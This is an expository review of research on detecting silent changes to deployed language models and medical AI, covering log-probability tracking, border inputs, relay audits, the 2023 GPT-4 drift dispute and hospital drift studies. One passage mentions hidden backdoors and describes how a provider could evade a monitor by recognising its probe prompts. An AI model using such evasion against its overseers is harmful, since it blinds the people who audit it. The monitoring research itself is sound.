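Suppose an automatic judge marks 4 per cent of 10,000 answers as wrong. On a separate random sample of 400, people find 9 per cent wrong and the judge finds 4.5 per cent. The estimated error rate is 4 + (9 − 4.5) = 8.5 per cent. The second term corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, though a better judge makes it more precise. If every answer this judge marked as wrong really was wrong, the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 740 human grades alone. Zhang and colleagues add limits that stay valid when the results are checked repeatedly, which controls false alarms without assuming anything about the judge's quality. If the fasting rule changes and the judge does not know it, the automatic grades stay the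 same and only the 400 human grades reflect the change.

Those 400 have to be a random sample of current use. Complaints provide some labels, but satisfied patients seldom write in. Waiting for every outcome also delays detection. In finance, Sanderink addresses this by scoring predictions on outcomes that are only partly complete. In breast screening, biopsies soon reveal which recalled women were healthy, but cancers among the women whom the model did not recall may not appear until a later examination. A monitor that relies on the early labels can therefore detect a rise in needless recalls well before it can detect a rise in missed cancers.

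## Laboratory tests of drift detectors

To calculate a monitor's detection power, staff need to know how far a change would move the quantity the monitor measures. They can use a formula to find how many graded answers they need to notice a rise in failures from 5 to 6 per cent. But they can't use it to find whether retraining the chatbot's model on a few more conversations would cause such a rise, or leave any visible trace. Researchers study such effects by making a known change to a system they control and running the detector on both versions. Many runs on the unchanged system give the false alarm rate, and runs on the changed one give the detection power for that change.

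For *Failing Loudly* (2019), an early comparison of drift detectors, Rabanser and colleagues altered images in known ways and tested the detectors on them. Much recent work concerns language models served through API endpoints, because a provider can change the model without telling its customers.

### Log probability tracking

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it calculates for every token in its vocabulary. Customers normally see only the token drawn, but some endpoints also return log probabilities (the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities), which carry far more information. If a change raised a token's probability from 40 to 41 per cent, a monitor that only counted tokens would need about 38,000 replies per window for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, while one that used the probability itself might need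 only a few.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a detector on this idea. It cannot simply check whether two readings are identical, because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different chips. The detector therefore treats each log probability as a noisy measurement and compares averages:

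1. It sends the single letter "x" to the endpoint N times before the suspected change and N times after it, and asks for one token in reply. In the laboratory N was 10.
2. It records the log probabilities that come with each reply. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the detector fills the gap with the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token i, it averages the N values before the change, giving a_i, and the N values after it, giving b_i.
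4. It averages the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.
5. It pools the 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. After many such splits, the p-value is the share that gave an S larger than or equal to the real one.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −1.20, −2.50 and −3.10 before an update and −1.26, −2.41 and −3.13 after it. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so S is 0.06. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a value that large, the p-value is 0.003 and the detector reports a change.

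The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, "before" and "after" are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them should make no difference. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, but it does assume that the replies are interchangeable. If all the later requests arrived at a busy hour or ran on another type of chip, the test could detect a difference even though the weights were the same. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because they regard any systematic change in the output as worth reporting, whatever its source.

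One arbitrary letter is enough to detect a change because most ways of altering a model affect nearly all its weights, and therefore shift nearly all its probabilities a little, including those for a reply to "x".

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change their detector could catch. It produces 58 variants of a language model, in five series. Within each series, the size of the change doubles from one variant to the next.

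| Change | Smallest to largest | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of all the weights) | 1 to 512 steps, each on one conversation | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (a cheaper method that trains a small add-on) | 1 to 512 steps, each on one conversation | 10 |
| Pruning: setting the smallest weights to zero | 1 in 1,024 weights to all of them | 11 |
| Pruning: setting randomly chosen weights to zero | 1 in 1,024 weights to all of them | 11 |
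| Adding random noise to every weight | Standard deviation of 1/32,768 to 1 | 16 |

For fine-tuning, the researchers used real conversations between users and GPT-4. They chose these because they resemble what the models would have written anyway, which makes the change subtle. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, for a total of 290 variants. They then compared each original with itself 1,000 times and each variant with its original 1,000 times. To reproduce the noise of a busy server, they mixed the test prompts with other people's requests.

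Each detector's score is its AUC, the area under the curve of detection power against false alarm rate. This equals the probability that the test statistic is larger for a comparison where the model changed than for one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One of the two rival methods, MMLU-ALG, asks 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and compares accuracy on each question. The other, Model Equality Testing (MET), compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

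| Method | Overall AUC | 95% interval | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 48 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | about 220,000 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | about 49,000 | $146 |

Log probability tracking is more than 2,000 times cheaper than the algebra questions and about 1,000 times cheaper than MET. It is also clearly more accurate than MET. Its lead in accuracy over the algebra questions is small and the intervals overlap, so the overall scores do not show which of the two is more accurate.

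The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one reading of each prompt per hour. At that rate, a window of ten readings after a change takes ten hours to fill. A hospital that wanted an answer within the hour would have to pay for ten readings at once, which would still cost almost nothing with this method.

The methods differ more clearly on single types of change. In the pruning series, MET reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were removed. The algebra questions reached it when one in 16 weights was removed, and log probability tracking reached it at about one in 1,000, the smallest change in the series. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, as the longest of 16 prompts, at 33 tokens, scored only about one percentage point higher than the letter "x".

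Detectors that behave very differently can have the same overall AUC. A method that always caught 83 per cent of the variants and did no better than chance on the rest would score 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.915. A method with the same moderate chance of catching every variant could also score 0.915. If its test statistics followed bell curves of equal width with and without a change, it would detect only about 35 per cent of changes at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. At that rate, an hourly test would still raise about 88 false alarms a year. Log probability tracking seems closer to the first kind and has the most trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, so its score depends on the share of LoRA variants in the benchmark.

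Real providers may also make changes that the benchmark leaves out. Chauvin and colleagues cite hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, as a reason to monitor endpoints, but none of the 58 variants has one. They also note that their method could miss a provider shortening replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, because this need not affect the first token. They think such changes are rare. A dishonest provider could recognise the monitor's prompts and send only those to the old model. An AUC from TinyChange doesn't estimate the power to detect either the shortened replies or this evasion.

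### Why LoRA fine-tuning is harder to detect

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all one million of its numbers. With the rank of 8 that TinyChange uses, LoRA adjusts the 16,000 numbers in B and A.

The resulting changes are much smaller. In one of the five models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Chauvin and colleagues measured the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights:

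| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

Their explanation is geometric. Any update to a matrix is a sum of independent components with sizes σ1, σ2, … (the singular values, in decreasing order), and the size of the whole update is √(σ1² + σ2² + …). An update of rank 8 has only eight components, so it matches the full update most closely when it copies the eight largest. Its size is then √(σ1² + … + σ8²), which cannot exceed the size of the full update.

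The limit on rank explains only part of why LoRA's updates are 3,000 times smaller. The eight largest of an update's 1,000 components must hold at least 8/1,000 of its total squared size, so the limit can shrink the update by a factor of at most √125, or about 11. The rest of the gap probably comes from the training settings. The LoRA runs changed only one group of layers and used the same very low learning rate (the size of each training step) as full fine-tuning. A provider that used a higher learning rate with LoRA would change the model more, and the detector might catch that change more easily than the TinyChange results suggest.

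### Border inputs

Log probability tracking works only where the endpoint returns log probabilities. The researchers surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that 23 per cent of reachable endpoints returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely reply.

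A case with two tokens shows why a near-tie is so sensitive. The model gives each token a score, and g is the gap between the two scores. The temperature T, a setting that users can often choose, controls how strongly the model favours the leader. The leader's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

If a small change to the model moves the gap by δ, then p moves by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The random variation in a single reply has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore

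p(1 − p) δ² / T².

With an exact tie, p is one half and the ratio is δ²/4T², which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−g/T), which is faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and almost any direction of change in the weights.

If a change moves the gap from 0 to 0.01 at a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and a monitor would need about 630,000 replies per window to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change raises the probability from 50 to 99.995 per cent, and a handful of replies would be enough. If the gap had started at 1, the model would return the same token every time at this lower temperature, both before and after the change.

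Exact ties occur in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to the server noise that also disturbs log probabilities. To find border inputs, they sent 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine models, repeating each prompt three times at a temperature of zero, and kept the prompts that got different answers. This yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

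The monitor then needs very few requests. It records 50 replies to each of five border inputs at the start, and three replies to each at every later check. Using several inputs reduces the risk of a false alarm. A border input with two equally likely answers will give three identical replies one time in four, even if nothing has changed. All five will do so by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, whereas a change that makes one answer more likely than the other can affect all five at once. Consistent with this, ten replies to each of five prompts gave better detection in the experiments than 50 replies to one.

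On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best text-only rival, MET at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61. MET reached 0.88 only when the researchers spent $67. For a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest change in that series, border inputs still scored 0.87. Log probability tracking did slightly better overall. These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table because this test covered more models and a wider range of changes.

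The method depends on the model. OLMo 2, one of the nine models, began every reply with the same token, so the researchers had to use the second token. Even the slightest change can break a tie, so a broken tie is little indication of how large the change was. It could result from a single training step or a thorough retraining.

### Swapped models, new settings and hidden prompts

Other experiments tested larger changes. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell 36 open models apart. The paper's own method offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars under different names, and records which one it picks. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compares the frequencies with those of a trusted copy. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of models, and so did two older methods that compare text. One of these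 was MET, which had scored only 0.670 on TinyChange. MET did better here because swapping one model for another is a much bigger change than most of those in TinyChange. A claim that a detector "catches 100 per cent of changes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which changes were tested.

When Wang and colleagues compared each of the 36 models with itself, neither AgentProv nor MET raised a false alarm. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 8 per cent. When they kept the same model but added a system prompt, as a provider might, the two text methods reported a different model in 67 and 53 per cent of cases, and AgentProv did so in 7 per cent.

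Wang and colleagues count all these alarms as false because they want to know whether a provider has substituted the model. A hospital may want to know when the provider changes the system prompt, since an instruction to keep answers short might lead the chatbot to leave out warnings about medicines. A monitor that overlooks most new system prompts would be a poor safeguard against that, even though the same 7 per cent is a good result when the aim is to detect substitution. An organisation therefore has to decide which changes it wants to detect before it can choose a detector.

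*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and might quietly substitute a cheaper one. Its test asks for choices from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they tend to choose. The test uses five such questions and 250 requests, and costs less than five cents. In 240 planted substitutions among 16 models, it had a high detection rate at the 5 per cent level. But configuration changes could also trigger an alarm when the model had not changed, and the effect varied from model to model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the test alone cannot show whether a discrepancy comes from a new model, an added tool or some other change in the service.

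A test of a continuous monitor covered changes of several kinds. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, ran a model on their own endpoint and had their monitor sample it every hour with 800 short requests. The monitor converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, measures the distance from the baseline and adds up the evidence from successive checks. Without touching the monitor, the researchers then made one change at a time:

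| Change | Example | Checks until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision of the weights | 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

In the last row, a slight change in temperature was too small to stand out in one check, but the monitor detected it by accumulating evidence over 18 hours. The third row shows that new serving software can set off an alarm as quickly as a new model can. The experiment is best read as a demonstration, because Leshin and colleagues do not report how often the monitor succeeds. One success in one trial, for instance, is compatible with a detection power as low as 5 per cent.

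Most of these detectors measure quantities that mean little to a user, such as the probability of a token or a preference among calendars. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used features that people can interpret, including emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They had five OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and compared the distribution of each feature between models. Simple features were enough to tell the models apart. An alarm from such a detector could indicate that a chatbot's tone had become more cheerful, but staff would still have to check whether its answers had become worse.

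### Tests of monitors that follow the error rate

A planted change is known to be real, but it may be harmless. TinyChange labels every variant as changed, without labelling any as worse. A model may serve patients just as well after one step of fine-tuning, in which case a detector that catches the change would pass the test but waste the hospital's time. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning system should detect harmful shifts and ignore benign ones. To test a monitor against that standard, researchers need to plant a change that raises the error rate, use the full set of labels to establish when the rate crossed the permitted limit, and measure how long the monitor took to respond.

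Timans and colleagues did this for their betting monitor. They trained an image classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object and had it flag any image that seemed not to belong. Then they mixed in photographs of house numbers, raising their share in steps of five percentage points. The system made an error when it flagged an ordinary photograph or let a house number through, and the permitted error rate was 10 per cent. They monitored the system at about 100 different settings of its flagging threshold and repeated the experiment 50 times. They compared the betting monitor with a simpler one that raises an alarm whenever the recent average error exceeds 10 per cent. In the results below, both monitors used a window of the last 50 steps.

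| Labels per step | Monitor | Average delay in steps | Settings with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recent average | 77 | 71% |
| 1 | Betting | 349 | 0% |
| 10 | Recent average | 68 | 4% |
| 10 | Betting | 176 | 0% |
| 50 | Recent average | 74 | 0% |
| 50 | Betting | 131 | 0% |

"Too many" here means false alarms in more than 10 per cent of the repetitions. With one label per step, the simple average had a short delay, partly because some of its alarms came before the error rate had crossed the threshold, but it raised too many false alarms at most settings. The betting monitor raised no false alarms in this experiment. This was more conservative than its guarantee required, and it lengthened the monitor's delay.

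With more labels per step, the betting monitor raised the alarm sooner but used more labels in total. It used about 350 labels between the violation and the alarm at one label per step, and more than 6,500 at 50 per step. A hospital that pays a nurse to grade chatbot answers would therefore have to pay more for a faster alarm. With 50 labels per step, the simple average also performed well. No setting exceeded the limit on false alarms, and the delay was little more than half the betting monitor's. The case for the more elaborate betting monitor is therefore strongest where labels are scarce.

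Zhang and colleagues tested whether automatic labels can make up for scarce true labels. Their monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to the images a classifier had to recognise, and a larger classifier supplied the automatic labels. The average error since the start crossed its limit at step 600. The monitor that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm before the experiment ended.

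In the second experiment, a small language model answered questions from standard tests, including medical ones. From step 200 the researchers gave it harder questions, and its average error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for the monitor that used true labels alone. With one true label per step, the automatic grades reduced the number of true labels needed after the crossing from about 250 to about 220. Alarms came earlier with better graders. When the monitor adjusted its reliance on the automatic grades as it ran, it raised the alarm on average at step 509 with the weakest grader and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

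These gains are useful but modest, and the settings were lenient. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed each monitor a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delays. In separate runs where the risk stayed within its limit, false alarms remained below the target, as the theory guarantees. A larger model had answered the harder questions wrongly, so the planted change was almost certain to do harm. The test is therefore a fair measure of detection speed, but it does not show how the monitor would respond to questions that were merely unfamiliar.

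Such monitors also do not identify the source of a problem, as Banerjee and Raju point out about the method of Zhang and colleagues and similar ones. This hardly matters in the laboratory, because the researchers know which problem they introduced.

Timans and colleagues also tested their monitor on natural changes by replaying old records in order. One set of records held 16 years of satellite images of buildings and land use. They trained a classifier on the first 11 years and monitored it on the last five. Another held about 12,000 readings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out. In both cases, the betting monitor was the fastest of the monitors with a guarantee against false alarms. The satellite classifier's error rate fell slightly in the second year before it rose steeply, unlike the steady steps in the house-number experiment. Replays keep the main advantage of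 laboratory tests, because the researchers have every label and can calculate when the error rate crossed the limit. But each replay tests a detector against only one history, and the researchers could choose these histories knowing that performance had declined.

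## Studies of AI systems in use

Unlike researchers running laboratory tests, those watching a live service usually don't know what changed or when, so they cannot calculate how often their detector was right. They can instead set the alarm threshold very high or compare the service with a copy they trust. Occasionally, a provider's own records show whether the detector was right.

### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

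Chauvin and colleagues applied log probability tracking, which needs only a one-token reply, to 189 endpoints from ten providers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and collected more than 1.7 million responses over more than four months. Few endpoints were available for the whole period, and the average endpoint provided about 12 weeks of data.

False alarms were the main danger. The tracking adds up to about 43 endpoint-years, or some 375,000 hourly comparisons, so a rule that misfired once in 10,000 comparisons would have produced about 37 alarms from noise alone. To limit them, the researchers set a strict threshold. Every hour they compared two adjacent windows of 24 readings and calculated S, the average shift in log probability. They reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, a shift that multiplies or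 divides a token's probability by about 2.7.

This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there were probably at most 35 separate events. Twelve standard deviations is strong evidence against chance, but it does not give a false alarm rate, because successive values of S share most of their readings and server noise may not follow a bell curve. The rule must also have missed many smaller changes that the same detector catches in the laboratory. The count is better read as a rough minimum than as an estimate of how often providers change their models.

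Comparisons between providers are weaker still. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, and OpenAI had none in 6.9. By the rule of three, OpenAI's record is compatible with up to 0.43 changes a year per endpoint, which is half the overall average. DeepSeek also had none, but its record covers only a tenth of a year, so it is very weak evidence. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, but most of the tracked endpoints served such models.

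In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or explained a specific change. The study therefore supports the claim that the outputs differed and, given the strict rule, that most of the differences were real, but it does not establish their causes. It also provides no evidence of harm, because a reply to the letter "x" does not show the quality of a model's answers. In one case on the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens.

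An outside monitor also depends on the provider's terms of service. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through the gateway OpenRouter. One-token requests stopped working there within the hour but still worked on OpenAI's own API.

### A change that a public log confirmed

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible replies are almost equally likely. They searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78 per cent of the endpoints. A hospital therefore could not count on the method working for its own chatbot. On two endpoints the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

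The continuous monitoring was a smaller exercise on an earlier set of endpoints. The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three replies a day to each of up to five prompts. They counted a change only if an endpoint's replies stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

That amounts to about 2.4 changes a year per endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the hourly study. The difference does not show that providers had begun to change their models more often, because the two studies covered different endpoints and used different detectors, and the border-input rule would count a much smaller change. The 2.4 figure is also based on only eight events, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.7.

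One of the eight alarms has the confirmation that the hourly study lacked. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January the provider redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The researchers suspect that two other alarms, on DeepSeek-V3 endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, had a similar cause, because Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January. This is plausible, but one company's changelog is only indirect evidence about two others.

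### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy and check whether a provider's endpoint behaves like it. Because the baseline is the model the provider claims to serve, the auditor can find a discrepancy that has existed since the endpoint launched. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models in *Model Equality Testing*, the paper that introduced MET. They tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit.

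Providers commonly run models at reduced numerical precision, so the researchers counted an endpoint as deviating only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 endpoints deviated by this standard. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one of them the replies varied less than the reference copy's. Asked to continue a paragraph about a book, the reference copy of Llama-3 8B named several publishers and dates, while Perplexity's version gave "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988" in all the samples the paper prints. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that could affect outputs. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

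The 20 endpoints that passed may still have differed slightly, since the test had limited power to detect small changes. The 11 failures do not show that the answers were worse. Gao and colleagues checked this with programming problems, which software can mark. The distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs had very different outputs but were equally inaccurate, because there are many ways to get a program wrong.

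Resellers of closed models are harder to audit, and customers have more reason to distrust them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited three in depth, with eight models each. They mainly used a fingerprinting method that compares a service's replies to a set of probing questions with those of known models.

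On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. The researchers measured a false alarm rate of 3 per cent on their own endpoints, which would produce fewer than one false mismatch in 24, so chance is unlikely to explain the total. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which fits the suspicion that resellers substitute cheaper models. But another endpoint, sold as GPT-5-mini, resembled the larger GPT-5, and a reseller would gain nothing from that substitution.

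The audit also showed that a customer could miss a problem by checking only a model's fingerprint or only its score on one benchmark. All three services' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the correct fingerprint, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own endpoint. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini, scored almost the same as the genuine model on a set of advanced science questions (43 against 45 per cent) but far worse on competition mathematics (3 against 14 per cent).

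Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about which model is running but does not prove it, and that a mismatch does not establish that anyone intended to deceive. They did not ask the resellers for an explanation because the resellers might have altered the service in response. They also do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not audit.

Changed settings can also cause a mismatch. Miao and colleagues measured how often this happens with their relay test, using known models rather than suspect relays. When they asked DeepSeek Flash for a particular style or format of answer, the test rejected the endpoint at least 99 per cent of the time, even though the model had not changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 per cent of the time under minor settings changes.

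### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

Public interest in this kind of evidence goes back to 2023, when many users believed GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. In a widely shared result from the paper's first version, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and was right 97.6 per cent of the time in March and 2.4 per cent in June (reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

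All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent without doing any arithmetic. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper, reported a second test on 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. This suggests that GPT-4 had switched from one default guess to the other. The critique distinguishes capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Further training can change behaviour drastically while leaving capability intact.

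Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and their revised results are less dramatic. The table gives these and several other results for GPT-4.

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, with a request to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite, without that request | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Programs that run and pass the tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
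| Programs that pass after removal of text that is not code | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

Given the revised figures, the critics also seem to have overstated their case slightly in calling the versions equally bad. If the March version still recognised 97.6 per cent of the primes, an overall score of 84 per cent means that it was right about some 70 per cent of the composites. The critics had used harder composites. To prevent shortcuts, they had excluded every number with a factor below 30, which removes about 19 in 20 of the composites in the range. The March version could apparently recognise many ordinary composites, such as even numbers, but it could not do the longer divisions that its answers presented as done.

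The first two rows of the table show where most of the difference came from. In March, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score by 24 points. In June, it did not follow the request and replied with an average of four characters, so the request did not affect its score. The way the model followed instructions had changed, and another prompt might have recovered the reasoning.

The programming result has a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the share of correct programs was 70 per cent in June, compared with 52 per cent in March. Even with only 50 problems, the original fall from 52 to 10 per cent is far larger than chance would produce, but the rise to 70 per cent is just short of the usual threshold for significance (z = 1.85 in a two-sample test). The data do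 not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, and the sample is too small to show that it had improved.

Of the five claims that monitoring may have to support, the first two held up in the dispute, namely that the outputs differed and that the difference was not due to chance. The researchers' best check on chance was an opinion survey, in which GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers between the two versions, compared with 3 to 7 per cent when they ran the same version twice. The immediate cause was already known, because OpenAI openly offered the March and June models as separate versions. The explanation for why the newer model followed instructions less faithfully remained a hypothesis. The paper does not support the popular theory that OpenAI had degraded the model to save money, and AI as Normal Technology notes that Zaharia confirmed the authors were not suggesting it.

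The harm depended on how people used GPT-4. A company that fed its code straight into another program would have seen most of it fail in June, while a programmer who copied the code by hand would hardly have noticed. Average scores also hid changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by about four points, but 12 per cent of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. The study did not assess whether the risk was acceptable, and its results could not settle that question.

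### Input drift and performance in a hospital

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used COVID-19 as a large natural change with a known date. The researchers took 239,235 chest X-rays made between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Ontario, and ran them in order through a model designed to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. At each step they compared a recent sample of 500 images with an earlier one, using both the images themselves and the model's outputs. Neither comparison required labels. They tracked the model's accuracy separately.

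The drift detector signalled the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both times after a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the same area under the curve used in the detector tests, but here it measures how well the model ranks images with a finding above images without it.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. Their results equally support the conclusion that data drift is a poor proxy for performance, because a drift detector raised an alarm when measured performance had not fallen. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies of monitoring, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) report that practitioners have likewise found that some shifts are harmless and some failures never show up as shifts. Kore and colleagues sensibly propose that hospitals use the drift alarm to decide when to pay for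 fresh labels and measure performance again.

The stable AUROC provides limited reassurance. It shows that the model ranked images for 14 established findings about as well as before, but not how well it would have served patients with a new disease. The labels also came from CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from radiologists' written reports. Rotalinti and colleagues note that CheXpert may label ambiguously worded reports inconsistently. If the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote their reports, the labels used to score the model may have changed along with the images.

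AUROC also fails to detect some shifts in the scores, because it depends only on their order. If a scanner update raises the score of every mammogram by the same amount, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but many more women exceed the threshold for recall. The software update that tripled recalls in the breast-screening case could in principle have left AUROC unchanged.

Averages over many findings can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures moved by less than 3 per cent, while scores for individual findings moved more. With 4,000 images in each sample, the drift detector detected a shift when an extra 5 per cent of the images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed an extra 30 per cent. The researchers could not explain the difference. With samples of 500, it never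 detected a rise in the share of men, even at the largest shift they tried. It did detect the pandemic with samples of that size, which suggests that the pandemic altered the images a great deal. It could not identify which change it had detected, since COVID-19 brought new lung findings and also kept other patients away.

Data drift can even distort measured performance. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that grades a fixed quota of cases each month. If it grades 90 men and 10 women, in line with its patients, and the model is wrong for 5 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the measured error rate is 6.5 per cent. If the patients become 90 per cent women and nobody changes the quota, the hospital will still measure 6.5 per cent when the true rate is 18.5 per cent. An input monitor would show that the sample no longer represented the patients.

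### When a correct warning prevents the event

Many hospital models predict a future event, such as sepsis, and staff use the prediction to prevent it. The model's output then changes the outcome that would have served as its label, which does not happen when the label describes something already present, such as a finding on a chest X-ray. Statisticians call this effect performativity, and Leest and colleagues say monitoring should examine feedback loops of this general kind.

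In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those who would deteriorate, and misses the other 40. The table shows what the hospital would measure if clinicians gave the extra treatment to every flagged patient and nobody else.

| Effect of treatment | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Warnings that appear correct | Deteriorations that the model flagged |
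|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Prevents two in three | 20 | 20% | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Prevents nine in ten | 6 | 6% | 6 of 46 (13%) |

The model is the same in every row, but it appears worse as the treatment becomes more effective. A monitor tracking its accuracy will correctly report a large drop. Staff who attributed the drop to concept drift might withdraw a useful model or retrain it on the new outcomes. The retrained model would learn that patients like those it used to flag are mostly safe, and would stop warning about them.

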